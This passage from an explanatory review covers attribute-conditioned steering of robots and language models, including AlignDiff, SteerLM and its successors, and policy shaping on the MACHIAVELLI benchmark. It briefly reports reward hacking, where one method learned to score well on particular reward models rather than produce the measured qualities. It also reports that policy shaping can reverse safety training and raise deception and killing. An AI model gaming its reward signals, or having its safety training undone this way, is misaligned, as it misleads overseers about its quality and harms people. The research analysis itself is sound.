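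A request in AlignDiff consists of a target vector, with values from 0 to 1, and a mask that marks the attributes the user cares about. For example, a user might ask the walker for a speed of 0.2 and a torso height of 0.8, and leave stride, leg preference and humanness unspecified. The mask is necessary because a stride of 0 means the weakest stride on the scale, so 0 can't also mean that the user has no preference.

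AlignDiff turns each requested value into a token, an entry in a table of learned vectors. It divides every attribute's range into V equal bands and gives each band its own token:

token = ⌊value × V⌋ + (i − 1) × V

Here i is the attribute's position in the list, and the half-brackets mean rounding down. A value of exactly 1 goes into the top band. With ten bands, a value of 0.37 gives token 3 for the first attribute and token 13 for the second, so the token identifies both the attribute and its strength. The program then multiplies the token's vector by 1 or 0, according to the mask, so an attribute left open contributes nothing. The bands also limit precision, because with ten of them, requests for 0.31 and 0.39 on the same attribute produce the same token.

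The network that receives these tokens is a diffusion model, the type of system behind many image generators. During training, the program adds random noise to a recorded clip, and the network learns to predict that noise from the noisy clip and its attribute values. To plan a movement, AlignDiff starts with the robot's current state, followed by pure noise in place of the future states. It removes a little of the predicted noise at a time until a plausible sequence of states remains. Since the network has learned what slow clips look like at every level of noise, a speed target of 0.2 leads it towards a slow plan.

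The masks vary at random during training, and sometimes they hide every attribute. The same network therefore learns to predict noise with a target and without one. A technique called classifier-free guidance exploits the difference:

guided prediction = (1 + g) × prediction with target − g × prediction without target

If the prediction is 0.6 with the target and 0.5 without it, and g is 1, the guided prediction is 2 × 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.7. Guidance exaggerates whatever the target changes about the prediction, which pushes the plan further in the requested direction.

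AlignDiff generates several plans in this way, and the attribute model scores each one. If the request is 0.2 for speed and 0.8 for torso height, a plan that scores (0.25, 0.7) has a squared error of 0.0025 + 0.01 = 0.0125, and a plan that scores (0.2, 0.6) has a squared error of 0.04. AlignDiff chooses the plan with the smaller error. The robot carries out the first step of that plan and then plans again from its new state.

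Changing the target in the middle of a walk therefore requires no training, only different tokens for the next plan. But the network has to run many times for each plan, and Dong and colleagues name slow planning as a limitation.

Training data sets another limit. To give the walker varied behaviour, the team trained 32 policies with rewards for randomly chosen speeds and torso heights, then recorded 3.2 million steps of them walking. The humanoid's data came from 40 such policies. The team therefore varied speed and height deliberately, while differences in stride or humanness were by-products. A user can request any value between 0 and 1, but the data may contain few examples of some values.

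Dong and colleagues compared AlignDiff with three other methods for following the same targets. Behaviour cloning trains a network to copy the recorded action, given the current state and the target. Sequence modelling does the same with a transformer that also reads the preceding states and actions. Temporal-difference (TD) learning is a form of reinforcement learning that estimates how much reward will follow each action. The team rewarded closeness to the target, much as RBA-Global does. All four methods used the same attribute model.

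The table shows the same area score as AlignDiff's test with different numbers of labels, so higher is better. The top three rows use scripted labels, and the bottom three use labels from crowd workers.

| Labels and robot | Behaviour cloning | Sequence modelling | TD learning | AlignDiff |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Scripted, hopper | 0.285 | 0.573 | 0.408 | 0.628 |
| Scripted, walker | 0.319 | 0.333 | 0.445 | 0.621 |
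| Scripted, humanoid | 0.252 | 0.258 | 0.258 | 0.327 |
| Human, hopper | 0.305 | 0.387 | 0.300 | 0.485 |
| Human, walker | 0.322 | 0.341 | 0.435 | 0.597 |
| Human, humanoid | 0.262 | 0.272 | 0.262 | 0.313 |

AlignDiff came first in every row, with a clear lead on the walker. Dong and colleagues report that the other methods learned no useful policy for the humanoid, and AlignDiff's score there was only about half its score on the walker.

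The comparison favours AlignDiff in one respect, because AlignDiff chooses among its plans using the same attribute model that produced these scores. Behaviour cloning and sequence modelling have no such step at run time, so some of AlignDiff's lead may come from this selection. Dong and colleagues also asked people to judge the videos, which gives an independent check.

AlignDiff, a diffusion planner, tolerated a moderate amount of random training data but performed much worse when half the dataset was random. When the team mixed random trajectories into the walker dataset, AlignDiff's score fell from 0.634 to 0.559 with 20% random data and to 0.384 with 50%. TD learning fell from 0.455 to 0.323 with 20%.

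### Writing the scores into the robot's instructions

Walkers and hoppers have simple bodies and don't handle objects. Torne and colleagues applied the idea to a real robot arm with two cameras, and called their method Freeform Preference Learning. They started with a large policy that other researchers had pretrained to turn images and written instructions into robot movements. They then added a list of attributes, which they call axes, to the instruction, with a score for each.

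The instruction to fold shorts is followed by ten scores, including 2.2 for the quality of the first fold, 1.2 for speed and −0.1 for damage to the surroundings. The scores are standardised, so 2.2 is well above average. During training, each recorded attempt is paired with the scores that the attribute model gave it, and the policy learns to reproduce the actions that led to those scores. This applies the idea behind reward-conditioned policies to many human-judged attributes at once.

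Afterwards, the user asks for high scores on the attributes that matter. The robot makes new attempts, people compare them, and the developers retrain the attribute model and the policy on the larger dataset. Targets can therefore improve the robot as well as adjust its behavior.

The four real tasks were folding shorts, plating toast, laying a table and putting a cube into one of three bowls. Each method got 20 attempts per task. Freeform Preference Learning succeeded in 75% of attempts on average, doing best at laying the table (94%) and worst at folding shorts (55%). The next best method, filtered imitation, averaged 37%. It copies demonstrations and any attempts that people marked as successful.

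Annotators gave several judgments per pair of videos, so Torne and colleagues tested whether the extra labels explained the gain. They trained another version on a single question about overall quality, with roughly as many judgments in most tasks, and it averaged only 34%. They found that overall judgments were often ambiguous. For example, one attempt at plating toast might use the gripper instead of the spatula, which is unhygienic, while another uses the spatula but drops the toast, and annotators could not easily say which was better.

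The results were closer on the two simulated tasks. In one, the robot had to put bread and then a can into the correct boxes without dropping either. Freeform Preference Learning succeeded in 84% of trials, compared with 79% for the version that used one overall question and the same number of labels. With three training runs each and standard errors of 6 to 9 percentage points, these results are too close to show which method is better. The second simulated task mainly tested combinations that were missing from the training data.

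In simulation, Torne and colleagues also tested fixed weights. They averaged the same attribute model's scores across the axes and trained a policy to imitate high-scoring attempts more strongly. This version succeeded in only 18% of trials with the bread and the can. Averaging lost most of the value of the human judgments, though it may not account for the whole difference, because the two versions also train the policy differently.

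The cube task is the most direct test of steering on the real robot. Given a request such as 2.0 for the orange bowl and small negative scores for the other two, the robot put the cube in the right bowl 81% of the time. The alternatives did so between 19% and 43% of the time, about what chance would give with three bowls, because they had no input for specifying a bowl.

This shows that the policy uses its targets, but choosing among three bowls doesn't test gradual control. Torne and colleagues report success rates and completion times for favourable settings, but not whether an arm given a speed target of 0.5 moves at about 0.5, or noticeably faster than one given a target of 0. AlignDiff's simulated results are better evidence of gradual control.

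The axes are also only partly "freeform." Annotators wrote their own for the toast task, but the researchers fixed them in advance for the other three. After training, the policy accepts only the axes it was trained with, so if a user later cares about noise, adding it to the instruction won't work.

Users must also choose the scores by hand, which is difficult. A speed score of 5 is far above the scores of most recorded attempts, so the policy has few examples to learn from. High scores on two axes can each be reasonable but together describe an attempt that nobody has seen or that the robot can't make. Torne and colleagues leave automatic score selection to future work.

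*TacStyle* (2026) makes such requests more convenient for robots that work by touch. It needs labels only for two opposite styles, such as the gentlest and the most forceful movements in a dataset. Users give instructions like "close gently" or "more gently than before", and a language model finds a suitable point among the styles the robot has learned. This resembles how people use RBA-Local, except that they can speak in ordinary phrases and the labels describe the ends of a scale instead of small steps along it.

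### From one user or task to another

All of these methods would be expensive if they needed new judgments for each new user and task. In 2026, several groups worked on reusing judgments, mostly across tasks rather than across users.

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) transferred preferences to tasks that had no human labels in *PrefO2O*. They collected 100 human comparisons of clips for each of a few source tasks and trained a network to represent what distinguishes the better clip from the worse. For a new task, the method finds source comparisons that resemble pairs of new clips and copies their labels, giving less weight to doubtful matches. Performance fell by only 5 to 15 percentage points when the new task also involved a different robot. But the method doesn't give users anything to adjust. The labels record which clip is better overall, and the tests measured how well the robot did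 its task.

*Self-Labeled Preference Transfer for Steerable Robot Manipulation* (2026) comes closer to attribute targets. Its model learns to recognise labelled preferences in source tasks, then labels demonstrations of a new task itself. The aim is a policy that responds to the same labels in both. The tests cover five preference axes in simulation and two transfers on real robots. The risk is that an old label fits the new behaviour badly, since a gentle way to close a drawer may not be a gentle way to lift an egg.

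*Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) handles differences between users by sorting them into a few groups and training one policy for each group. This limits how much testing a company has to do. In the United States, powered exoskeletons for medical use need software validation and clinical evaluation, and a separate policy for every patient would multiply that work. The method assigns each user to the group whose reward model best explains that person's "good" and "bad" labels, retrains the reward models on the new groups, and repeats.

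Kim and colleagues used scripts to simulate 30 users, whose preferences were weighted sums of three movement features. With 50 to 100 labels from each user, three or five group policies satisfied these users better than a single shared policy or 30 individual ones. The individual policies did worse because each had so few labels to learn from. Satisfaction was measured among the same users whose labels had formed the groups. A new user could presumably label a few clips and join the best-fitting group, but the main experiments did not test this.

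Validation is a serious concern for attribute targets. A company can test five policies one by one, but no one can test every combination of targets that an attribute-conditioned policy accepts. The advantage of such a policy is that a user whose taste fits none of the groups can still ask for what they want.

Attribute targets also need less transfer between users. Hwang and colleagues estimate a new user's weights from that person's own feedback, while a new user of AlignDiff sets values on a scale that other people's judgments have already defined. The policy stays the same in both cases. But the new AlignDiff user has to understand the scale as the crowd workers did, because asking for a more human-like walk produces whatever the crowd workers thought looked human.

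Researchers have started to build shared tests for these abilities. *LIBERO-PeRM* (2026) scores a robot separately on completing a task and satisfying the stated preference. Its experiments cover preferences about motion and skills, as well as whole user profiles, including requests that conflict.

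## How do language models learn to follow targets?

Developers can give a language model its target vector by writing the numbers into the prompt, without adding a separate planner or new inputs to the network. Dong and colleagues built SteerLM this way in 2023. Later methods mostly keep the numbers in the prompt but change what the numbers mean or how developers train the model to follow them.

### SteerLM's four steps

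Dong and colleagues first trained an attribute model on seven of the 13 attributes that volunteers had rated in Open Assistant, after converting the original scores of 0 to 1 to SteerLM's ten levels. They dropped attributes such as hate speech and personal information, which nobody would want to increase. The attribute model learns to write an answer's values as a line of text that starts "quality:6,toxicity:0,humor:9,creativity:0" and continues with violence, helpfulness and inappropriateness.

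In the second step, the attribute model relabelled Open Assistant and labelled HH-RLHF, a collection of 348,600 conversations that had no attribute values.

The third step reverses the order of the text. The attribute line now comes before the answer, and the team fine-tuned a fresh copy of the language model to produce the answer that follows. If x is the prompt, v the attribute line and y<sub>t</sub> the t-th word of the recorded answer, the loss is

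L = − Σ<sub>t</sub> log P(y<sub>t</sub> | v, x, y<sub>1</sub>, …, y<sub>t−1</sub>)

This is the ordinary loss for supervised fine-tuning, except that the model can also use v to predict the next word.

Putting a quality label before each answer makes poor answers useful for training, just as clumsy trajectories are useful for training reward-conditioned policies. Suppose the data contains two answers to the same question, a careful one with quality 9 and a sloppy one with quality 2. Without labels, the model fits the data best by giving each answer a probability of one half, so it learns to be sloppy half the time. The penalty for each answer is −log 0.5, or 0.69. With labels, the model can give the careful answer a probability of 0.95 after "quality:9" and the sloppy answer 0.95 after "quality:2", which cuts the penalty to 0.05.

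In the fourth step, the model generates its own training data. Dong and colleagues listed every combination of attribute values that occurred in the data with a quality of 9, drew from this list at random, and had the model write several answers to each training prompt. The attribute model then scored the answers, and the team fine-tuned the model again on the answers labeled with these scores, even if these differed from the scores requested. For example, if a request for quality 9 produced an answer that scored 6, that answer became a training example for quality 6.

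### What the labels added

SteerLM and ChatGPT-3.5 each answered 80 varied prompts, and the team had GPT-4 compare their answers and rate the quality of each from 1 to 10. The table shows each SteerLM version's total score as a percentage of ChatGPT-3.5's. Each row adds one ingredient to the row above.

| Version of the 43-billion-parameter model | Share of ChatGPT-3.5's score |
|---|---:|
| Fine-tuned on Open Assistant without attributes | 79.7% |
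| With human attribute labels | 96.2% |
| With extra training on the 3,400 best answers | 98.1% |
| With predicted labels in place of human ones | 102.7% |
| With HH-RLHF and a small dataset about the model's identity | 103.7% |
| With the model's own answers (step four) | 104.2% |

The differences between the rows are now more interesting than the final score because ChatGPT-3.5 is long obsolete. Most of the gain came from adding the labels to the same conversations. The next largest gain came from replacing human labels with the attribute model's predictions, which fits the idea that a trained network averages out the differences between strict and lenient annotators. The last half-point is less certain. Scores varied by only about 0.2 points when the same answers were judged repeatedly, but that figure doesn't include the variation from retraining the model.

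All the attribute-conditioned versions in this test received the same request, 9 for quality and helpfulness and 0 for everything else, so the ablation shows that labels can improve a model's best answers but not whether a request for quality 5 produces a middling one. Only small separate tests of toxicity and humour looked at intermediate settings.

Dong and colleagues also recruited 12 volunteers with university educations and coding backgrounds to rank answers from three models without knowing which model wrote each answer. They summarised the rankings as Elo ratings, a scale from chess on which a larger gap means a more predictable winner. SteerLM scored 1040, ChatGPT-3.5 scored 981, and Guanaco, an open model with 65 billion parameters, scored 977. The 95% interval is 951 to 1126 for SteerLM and 897 to 1070 for ChatGPT-3.5. These intervals overlap so much that the human test alone can't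 establish that SteerLM was better.

Length complicates both tests. SteerLM's answers averaged 1,906 characters, compared with 1,193 for ChatGPT-3.5, and GPT-4 tends to rate longer answers higher when it acts as a judge. SteerLM's lead over ChatGPT-3.5 was 116 points with GPT-4 as judge but 59 with human judges. Its lead over Guanaco, whose answers averaged 1,648 characters, fell only from 74 to 63. A judge that favoured length would produce this pattern, although with such wide intervals the evidence is only suggestive. Dong and colleagues considered the bias slight because SteerLM led its closest rival by 74 points with GPT-4 as judge and by 59 with human judges, but that rival was Guanaco in the first case and ChatGPT-3.5 in the second. People may also prefer longer answers to some extent. None of SteerLM's seven attributes was verbosity, so users who found the answers too long could not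 set a lower target for it.

### Making the output match the request

SteerLM's loss compares the model's predictions with recorded answers, one word at a time. It doesn't measure whether a complete answer written by the model has the requested attributes. If the humour value does little to help predict the recorded words, the model can ignore it with almost no increase in loss. Step four doesn't fix this, because it relabels an answer that misses its target as a correct example of a different target.

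Wang and colleagues identified this weakness in the HelpSteer2 paper and proposed SteerLM 2.0 to correct it. They begin by working out what a perfect attribute-conditioned model would do. An ordinary language model gives P(y | x), the probability of answer y to prompt x. The attribute model gives P(a | x, y), the probability that the answer has attribute values a. Bayes' rule combines them:

P(y | a, x) = P(a | x, y) × P(y | x) / P(a | x)

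The denominator is the same for every answer, so an answer's ideal probability is proportional to how likely it was anyway, multiplied by how well it fits the request.

Suppose a user asks for a verbosity of 1, and only three answers are possible.

| Answer | Ordinary probability | Chance that its verbosity is 1 | Product | Ideal probability |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Short | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.12 | 0.48 |
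| Medium | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| Long | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.03 | 0.12 |

The products add up to 0.25, and dividing each by 0.25 gives the last column. The short answer has gone from the least likely to the most likely.

Training then has to move the real model, Q, towards this ideal. Wang and colleagues measure the distance between them with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ<sub>y</sub> P(y | a, x) × log [P(y | a, x) / Q(y | a, x)]

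The divergence is 0 when P and Q agree exactly and grows as Q gives too little probability to answers that P favours. If the original SteerLM gives the three answers probabilities of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2, the divergence is 0.226 − 0.089 − 0.061, or about 0.075.

A real prompt has too many possible answers to list, so the method works from samples. The original SteerLM generates ten answers, and each gets a weight equal to its product from Bayes' rule divided by the probability that SteerLM generates it. The division corrects for SteerLM generating some answers more often than others. If the three answers above each turned up once, their weights would be 0.12/0.3 = 0.4, 0.10/0.5 = 0.2 and 0.03/0.2 = 0.15. Rescaled to add up to 1, these are 0.53, 0.27 and 0.20. The method then subtracts a baseline that reflects the model's current probabilities. At the start of training, this baseline is one third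 for each answer. The remainders are +0.20, −0.07 and −0.13, so the update makes the short answer more likely and the other two less likely.

Because the HelpSteer2 attribute model outputs a single score rather than a probability, Wang and colleagues also spread each score over nearby values with a beta distribution, a bell-like curve confined to a fixed range. They chose its width to match the spread in their data. For example, a predicted verbosity of 3 out of 4 gets a standard deviation of about 0.35 points.

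Even the ideal model doesn't match every request. In the example, it still gives a long answer 12% of the time, because the ordinary model often writes long answers and the attribute model assigns some probability to this one not being verbose. Bayes' rule balances the request against what the ordinary model would write. This protects the user from strange answers that happen to score well, but it also makes answers to unusual requests more ordinary than the user asked for.

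The team tested the method on Llama 3 70B, with 20,000 prompts and two rounds of training. The table shows three benchmarks of general answer quality, all scored by language models.

| Model | MT-Bench (out of 10) | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Arena Hard |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Fine-tuning without attributes | 7.96 | 32.87 | 39.6 |
| SteerLM | 8.17 | 31.10 | 39.3 |
| SteerLM 2.0, one round | 8.24 | 31.10 | 38.8 |
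| SteerLM 2.0, two rounds | 8.28 | 29.93 | 39.1 |

MT-Bench scores rose with each round, while the other two scores stayed level or dropped slightly, mostly within their margins of error. The team used MT-Bench to choose which saved copy of each model to keep, which favours higher scores on that benchmark.

A larger gap in the evidence is that Wang and colleagues trained SteerLM 2.0 on a single target vector: 4 for helpfulness, correctness and coherence, and 2 for complexity and verbosity. They acknowledge that in theory the method should sample many combinations, but their aim was good general answers. Training on one target gives the model no further practice at distinguishing between targets. So although the derivation explains how to enforce a target, the experiment doesn't show that SteerLM 2.0 follows a wider range of targets than its predecessor.

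### Weights, directions and scores

In February 2024, three other groups published methods for conditioning a language model on several scores. The methods differ most in what the user has to provide.

In *Rewards-in-Context* (Yang, Pan and colleagues, 2024), the user sets weights that add up to 1, such as 0.8 for harmlessness and 0.2 for helpfulness, but the model receives target scores. During training, existing reward models score each recorded answer, and the language model learns to produce that answer from a prompt that includes the scores to one decimal place, much as in SteerLM's third step. The model then writes 20,000 answers to prompts that set every target score but one to its maximum. The researchers discard any answer that falls below a threshold on all the scores and train the model on the rest. They ran this second stage up to twice in their experiments.

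A formula turns the user's weights into targets. With two scores, any weight of at least one half becomes a request for the highest value in the data, and a smaller weight w becomes

target = 2w × (highest − lowest) + lowest

If both scores run from −2 to 3, weights of 0.8 for harmlessness and 0.2 for helpfulness become targets of 3 and 2 × 0.2 × 5 − 2 = 0. A proportional rule would give targets of 2 and −1, both lower than the model might be able to reach. The proportional rule did worse in the experiments.

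The team fine-tuned Llama 2 7B and measured the average reward scores of its answers to 2,000 test prompts at each of several weightings. It achieved better trade-offs than models the team had trained separately for five weightings with reinforcement learning, and the whole procedure took 153 GPU hours instead of 1,477. However, the scores came from the same reward models that had labelled the training data, so an answer that exploited their mistakes would have counted as a success.

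*Arithmetic Control of LLMs for Diverse User Preferences*, by Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024, a different team from HelpSteer2's), introduces Directional Preference Alignment, which replaces the weights with a direction. The user gives one number for helpfulness and one for verbosity, whose squares add up to 1. At (0.8, −0.6), an answer earns 0.8 points for each point of helpfulness and loses 0.6 for each point of verbosity. An answer with a helpfulness of 70 and a verbosity of 60 therefore earns 56 − 36 = 20, while one with 60 and 30 earns 48 − 18 = 30 and scores higher. At (1, 0), only helpfulness counts, so the first answer would score higher.

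For each prompt, the program drew five directions. The model wrote 16 answers for each direction, and the program kept the one with the highest reward. The team fine-tuned Mistral 7B on the selected answers and repeated this over four rounds. Its attribute model learned verbosity from HelpSteer's human ratings, but the ratings behind the helpfulness score came from GPT-4.

By that attribute model's scores, the resulting model was more helpful at each level of verbosity than a SteerLM model trained on the same prompts. It also scored higher than a model trained with direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method that learns from pairs of answers without a separate reward model. With GPT-4 Turbo as an independent judge, it still beat SteerLM but was only competitive with DPO. Wang, Lin and colleagues suggest that their attribute model and GPT-4 Turbo score answers by different criteria.

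They also make the best argument against SteerLM's targets, which is that a user can request a combination of scores that may be impossible. For example, a user could ask for a summary of *Romeo and Juliet* with a helpfulness of 10 and a verbosity of 1. If no such summary exists, SteerLM's output is unpredictable, because its training contained nothing like the request. A direction avoids this problem because some answer always scores highest along it. Like other weights, though, a direction doesn't specify an amount. Users also can't ask for longer answers, because the team trained only on directions that ignore or penalise verbosity.

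In *Controllable Preference Optimization*, Guo, Cui and colleagues (2024) keep explicit targets and penalise the model for missing them. The user sets a score from 1 to 5 for helpfulness, honesty or harmlessness, and can leave any of them open. Training starts with SteerLM-style fine-tuning on labelled answers. A second stage uses a version of DPO, which makes the better answer of each pair more likely and the worse one less likely. Here, which answer is better depends on the request. Each attribute that the user has set contributes

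−λ × |actual score − requested score|

and each open attribute contributes its actual score. The program then takes a weighted sum. Suppose the user asks for a helpfulness of 3 and leaves honesty open, with λ = 1 and equal weights of 0.5. An answer with a helpfulness of 5 and an honesty of 4 gets 0.5 × (−2) + 0.5 × 4 = 1. An answer that scores 3 on both gets 0 + 1.5 = 1.5, and so becomes the preferred one. With no request at all, the first answer would win by 4.5 to 3.

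Guo and colleagues trained Mistral 7B on helpfulness and honesty mainly with scores from GPT-4. For harmlessness, they used human preferences and a new set of harmful requests. They report that fine-tuning with labels gave some control over these attributes, that ordinary DPO weakened it, and that their version of DPO kept it while improving the answers. A larger λ made the model follow requests more closely, but beyond a point the answers got worse, and they settled on 0.4.

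The table shows GPT-4's scores out of 10 on a separate benchmark for each attribute. Curry-DPO is a variant that trains on different objectives in separate rounds.

| Model and request | Helpfulness | Honesty | Harmlessness | Average |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| DPO | 5.99 | 8.02 | 5.14 | 6.38 |
| Curry-DPO | 6.90 | 8.22 | 5.02 | 6.71 |
| Guo and colleagues, helpfulness 5 | 7.11 | 8.30 | 3.37 | 6.26 |
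| Guo and colleagues, honesty 5 | 6.22 | 8.66 | 5.27 | 6.71 |
| Guo and colleagues, harmlessness 5 | 4.09 | 6.37 | 7.30 | 5.92 |

The headline average of 7.69 combines the best score from each column, so it measures performance when the user changes the request to suit each benchmark. Changing the request is a reasonable way to use a controllable model, provided that someone knows in advance which prompts are dangerous. No single request in the table had a higher average than Curry-DPO. Human annotators rescored a sample of the answers and came close to GPT-4's averages, so GPT-4's reliability as a judge is a smaller concern here.

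The formula should also push open attributes as high as possible, but in one of the team's examples the trained model fell far short of this. Asked how to hide money from the police, with helpfulness and honesty set to 5 and harmlessness left open, it listed techniques. When harmlessness was also set to 5, it warned that hiding the money was illegal and discussed lawful ways to manage money.

### Later methods and current practice

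Newer methods have returned to reinforcement learning, which SteerLM was meant to make unnecessary. In *One Model for All*, He, Yang and colleagues (2026) train a single model to increase several rewards while keeping their averages close to a vector that the user sets. If the vector is (0.7, 0.3) and the average rewards are (0.5, 0.5), the mean squared difference is 0.04, and training penalizes the model for any amount above a threshold. The same numbers also weight the rewards, so they serve as both target amounts and priorities. In two tests with Llama models, the order of the results matched the order of the requests perfectly (a rank correlation of 1.00), compared with an average of 0.85 for Rewards-in-Context. However, rank correlation does not measure how much the results change from one request to the next, and reward models did all the scoring.

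Lee, Cho and Park (2026), in *Which Preferences to Train On?*, train a language model to follow plain-language weights such as "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful". Earlier methods, such as MO-ODPO (2025), draw training weights from a distribution that developers fix in advance. Lee and colleagues found that the best distribution depends on the attributes. Drawing mostly balanced weights worked for harmlessness and helpfulness but left the model with a narrow range on humour and helpfulness. Their method, MAESTRO, shifts the distribution during training towards the weights on which the model currently scores lowest. Training with MAESTRO took about 9 hours of GPU time, compared with 20 for Rewards-in-Context on the same hardware.

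The researchers also rescored every method's answers with reward models not used in training. MAESTRO stayed ahead, but Rewards-in-Context's scores fell sharply. It had evidently learned to score well on particular reward models rather than to produce the qualities they were supposed to measure.

Extreme requests remain difficult to meet. *You Can't Prefer Emotions You Don't Sample* (2026) reports that models trained with DPO express less emotion than users request. The proposed cause is that the answers sampled for training rarely include strong emotion, which leaves DPO few such examples to reinforce. Drawing targets evenly from the whole range and sampling more varied answers reduced the shortfall in how positive or negative the text was, but didn't remove it.

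Written instructions are the obvious alternative to this training, but the evidence on how well they work varies in quality. When Lee and colleagues gave the same percentages to the base model without training it, the range of its answers was only a quarter to a fifth as wide as MAESTRO's. That model was Llama 2 7B, from 2023, so the result is a poor guide to how a current assistant would respond. *From Words to Widgets for Controllable LLM Generation* (2026) compared instructions such as "formality: 2/7" with a method that adjusts the model as it generates text. The written numbers changed the output less on at least 29 of 35 dimensions, according to a language-model judge that the team had checked against human ratings.

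It is less clear what the leading assistants use. He and colleagues write that developers generally align language models with fixed preferences, but the model reports they cite for this date from 2022 to 2024. NVIDIA, where both SteerLM papers originated, used the method on some of its own models in 2024. Wang and colleagues then used those models to write some of HelpSteer2's answers, with random attribute values to vary the style. This shows that attribute-conditioned training was useful for producing data, but not that any leading assistant depends on it. ChatGPT's three options for warmth don't show that either, because OpenAI could produce them by training the model on attribute labels or by adding a sentence to the prompt.

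## Can a trained agent be steered without retraining?

Training an agent to follow targets takes data and time. A developer who already has a working agent may be short of both, or may need to change its priorities faster than a training run allows. Policy shaping and activation steering can steer the agent without changing the trained network's weights. Policy shaping adjusts the action probabilities that the network outputs, while activation steering changes the network's internal signals as it runs.

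### Mixing attribute scores into an agent's choices

*Aligning Machiavellian Agents* (Mujtaba, Hu et al., 2025) tested policy shaping on MACHIAVELLI, a benchmark of 134 text games that measures how often agents behave unethically in pursuit of a goal. Each game is a branching story in which the player reads a scene and picks an action from a list. Labels record whether an action involves violations such as killing, deception or stealing, and how much power it gives the player, so a program can count the violations in a whole game.

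The team picked ten of the 30 test games, those with the best coverage of the attributes, and trained a separate agent on each with reinforcement learning. These agents learned only to score points. Their networks take in a scene and one possible action and return a Q-value, which estimates the total reward that will follow. A function called softmax turns the Q-values into probabilities by taking the exponential of each and dividing by the sum. (With two options, this is the Bradley–Terry formula.)

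The team also trained a small language model, ModernBERT, as a classifier for each attribute, using games outside the test set. The classifier reads the scene and an action, and its score is higher the more likely the attribute is to be present. To discourage an attribute, the method reverses the sign of the scores before applying softmax, so the least suspicious action gets the highest probability. It then mixes the two sets of probabilities:

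π(a) = (1 − α) × P<sub>reward</sub>(a) + α × P<sub>attribute</sub>(a)

Here π(a) is the final probability of action a, and α is a number from 0 to 1 that sets the classifier's share. If there are several attributes, P<sub>attribute</sub> is the average of their separate probabilities.

In one scene from the benchmark, the player stands over a wounded man and can either snap his neck or take his supplies and leave him alive. Suppose the player can also bandage the wound, and the three actions have the following Q-values and killing scores.

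| Action | Q-value | P<sub>reward</sub> | Killing score | P<sub>attribute</sub> | Mixture, α = 0.5 | Mixture, α = 0.8 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Snap his neck | 2 | 0.665 | 3 | 0.005 | 0.335 | 0.137 |
| Take his supplies | 1 | 0.245 | −1 | 0.268 | 0.256 | 0.263 |
| Bandage the wound | 0 | 0.090 | −2 | 0.727 | 0.409 | 0.600 |

At α = 0.5, bandaging the wound becomes the most likely action, but the agent still kills the man a third of the time. Averaging can't rule out an action, because every action keeps at least 1 − α of its original probability, whatever the classifier's output. Multiplying the two probabilities and rescaling, as SteerLM 2.0 does using Bayes' rule, would have cut the chance of killing to about 2%.

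Users of this method choose a direction for each attribute, less or more, and a value for α. They cannot set a target amount, such as "at most one theft per game". The only way to find out how many thefts α = 0.5 produces is to play the games and count.

### Fewer violations, far fewer points

The table compares the shaped agents with several others. Points are a percentage of the maximum, and the other columns are scaled so that an agent choosing at random scores 100. The "artificial conscience", a method from the benchmark's creators, subtracts a penalty during training from the Q-value of any action that a classifier flags as harmful.

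| Agent | Points | All violations | Power-seeking | Killing |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Random choice | 12.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Trained for reward only | 29.7 | 162.1 | 163.7 | 162.2 |
| Policy shaping, α = 0.2 | 19.2 | 106.0 | 103.1 | 104.0 |
| Policy shaping, α = 0.5 | 15.6 | 100.1 | 96.4 | 101.0 |
| Policy shaping, α = 1 | 11.9 | 94.7 | 87.9 | 50.4 |
| Artificial conscience | 27.7 | 105.7 | 106.3 | 102.3 |
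| Language model | 12.8 | 103.6 | 101.0 | 80.8 |
| Language model told to be good | 12.4 | 97.0 | 99.4 | 77.2 |

Mujtaba and colleagues emphasise that shaping at α = 0.5 lowers violations by 62 points and power-seeking by 67. These reductions are large, but the agent loses most of its skill. Training for reward had raised its score from 12.0, the level of random choice, to 29.7. At α = 0.5 it keeps only a fifth of that gain, and at α = 1 it keeps none, because the Q-values then have no influence.

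The fairest comparison with training is at α = 0.2, where the shaped agent commits about as many violations as the agent with the artificial conscience. The shaped agent earns 19.2 points and the other earns 27.7. If total violations are the measure, a developer who can retrain would therefore do better to retrain.

Shaping did better than the conscience on single attributes. Each shaped agent discouraged one attribute, and the killing column shows the agents that discouraged killing. At α = 1, their killing score was half that of the agent with the conscience. For non-physical harm, such as bullying, shaping scored 59 and the conscience 124. The conscience covers all kinds of harm together, so a developer can't target one kind without retraining.

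One likely reason a small α lowers the score so much is that points in these games depend on long chains of choices. If the classifier's probabilities determine one action in five, the agent gets through ten decisions in a row without them only 0.8<sup>10</sup>, or 11%, of the time, and one detour can close off a high-scoring branch of the story. According to the paper, some scenes also require a violation to make progress.

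False alarms probably lower the agent's score further. The classifiers find about 90% of the actions that have the attribute they look for, but such actions are rare. Judging by the reported scores, only about 11% of the actions flagged as killing actually involve it. Mujtaba and colleagues consider this acceptable because a false alarm only makes the agent more cautious. But each one also pushes the agent away from an action that may have been harmless and worth points.

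The results are less certain for some attributes than the table suggests. The reductions in stealing, spying and trespassing were not statistically significant, because the reward-trained agent's violations varied widely across only ten games. For physical harm, the paper's main results give the shaped agents scores of 85 and 62, while its appendix gives 104 and 91.

Policy shaping can also undo safety training. Using the classifiers to encourage violations in the agents with the artificial conscience raised the deception score from 98 to 162 at α = 0.8, and the killing score from 102 to 163. The paper presents this as useful where the original training aimed at the wrong values. It also lets anyone who controls the action probabilities reverse that training without changing the network.

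### Who labelled the games?

The policy-shaping paper describes its labels as a gold standard from a set of experts, and elsewhere mentions consensus among crowdworkers. *Porting MACHIAVELLI to Inspect*, a 2026 forum post whose author rebuilt the benchmark for a standard testing framework, reports instead that a language model wrote the annotations and that the benchmark's creators checked that they correlated well with human labels.

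The post is more specific, and its author had worked through the benchmark's code and data, so it is probably right. If so, the classifiers learned to reproduce a language model's labels, and the violations were then counted using labels from the same source. This matters little for killing, which is usually obvious from the text, but more for fairness, where people disagree more and the classifier was right only 67% of the time.

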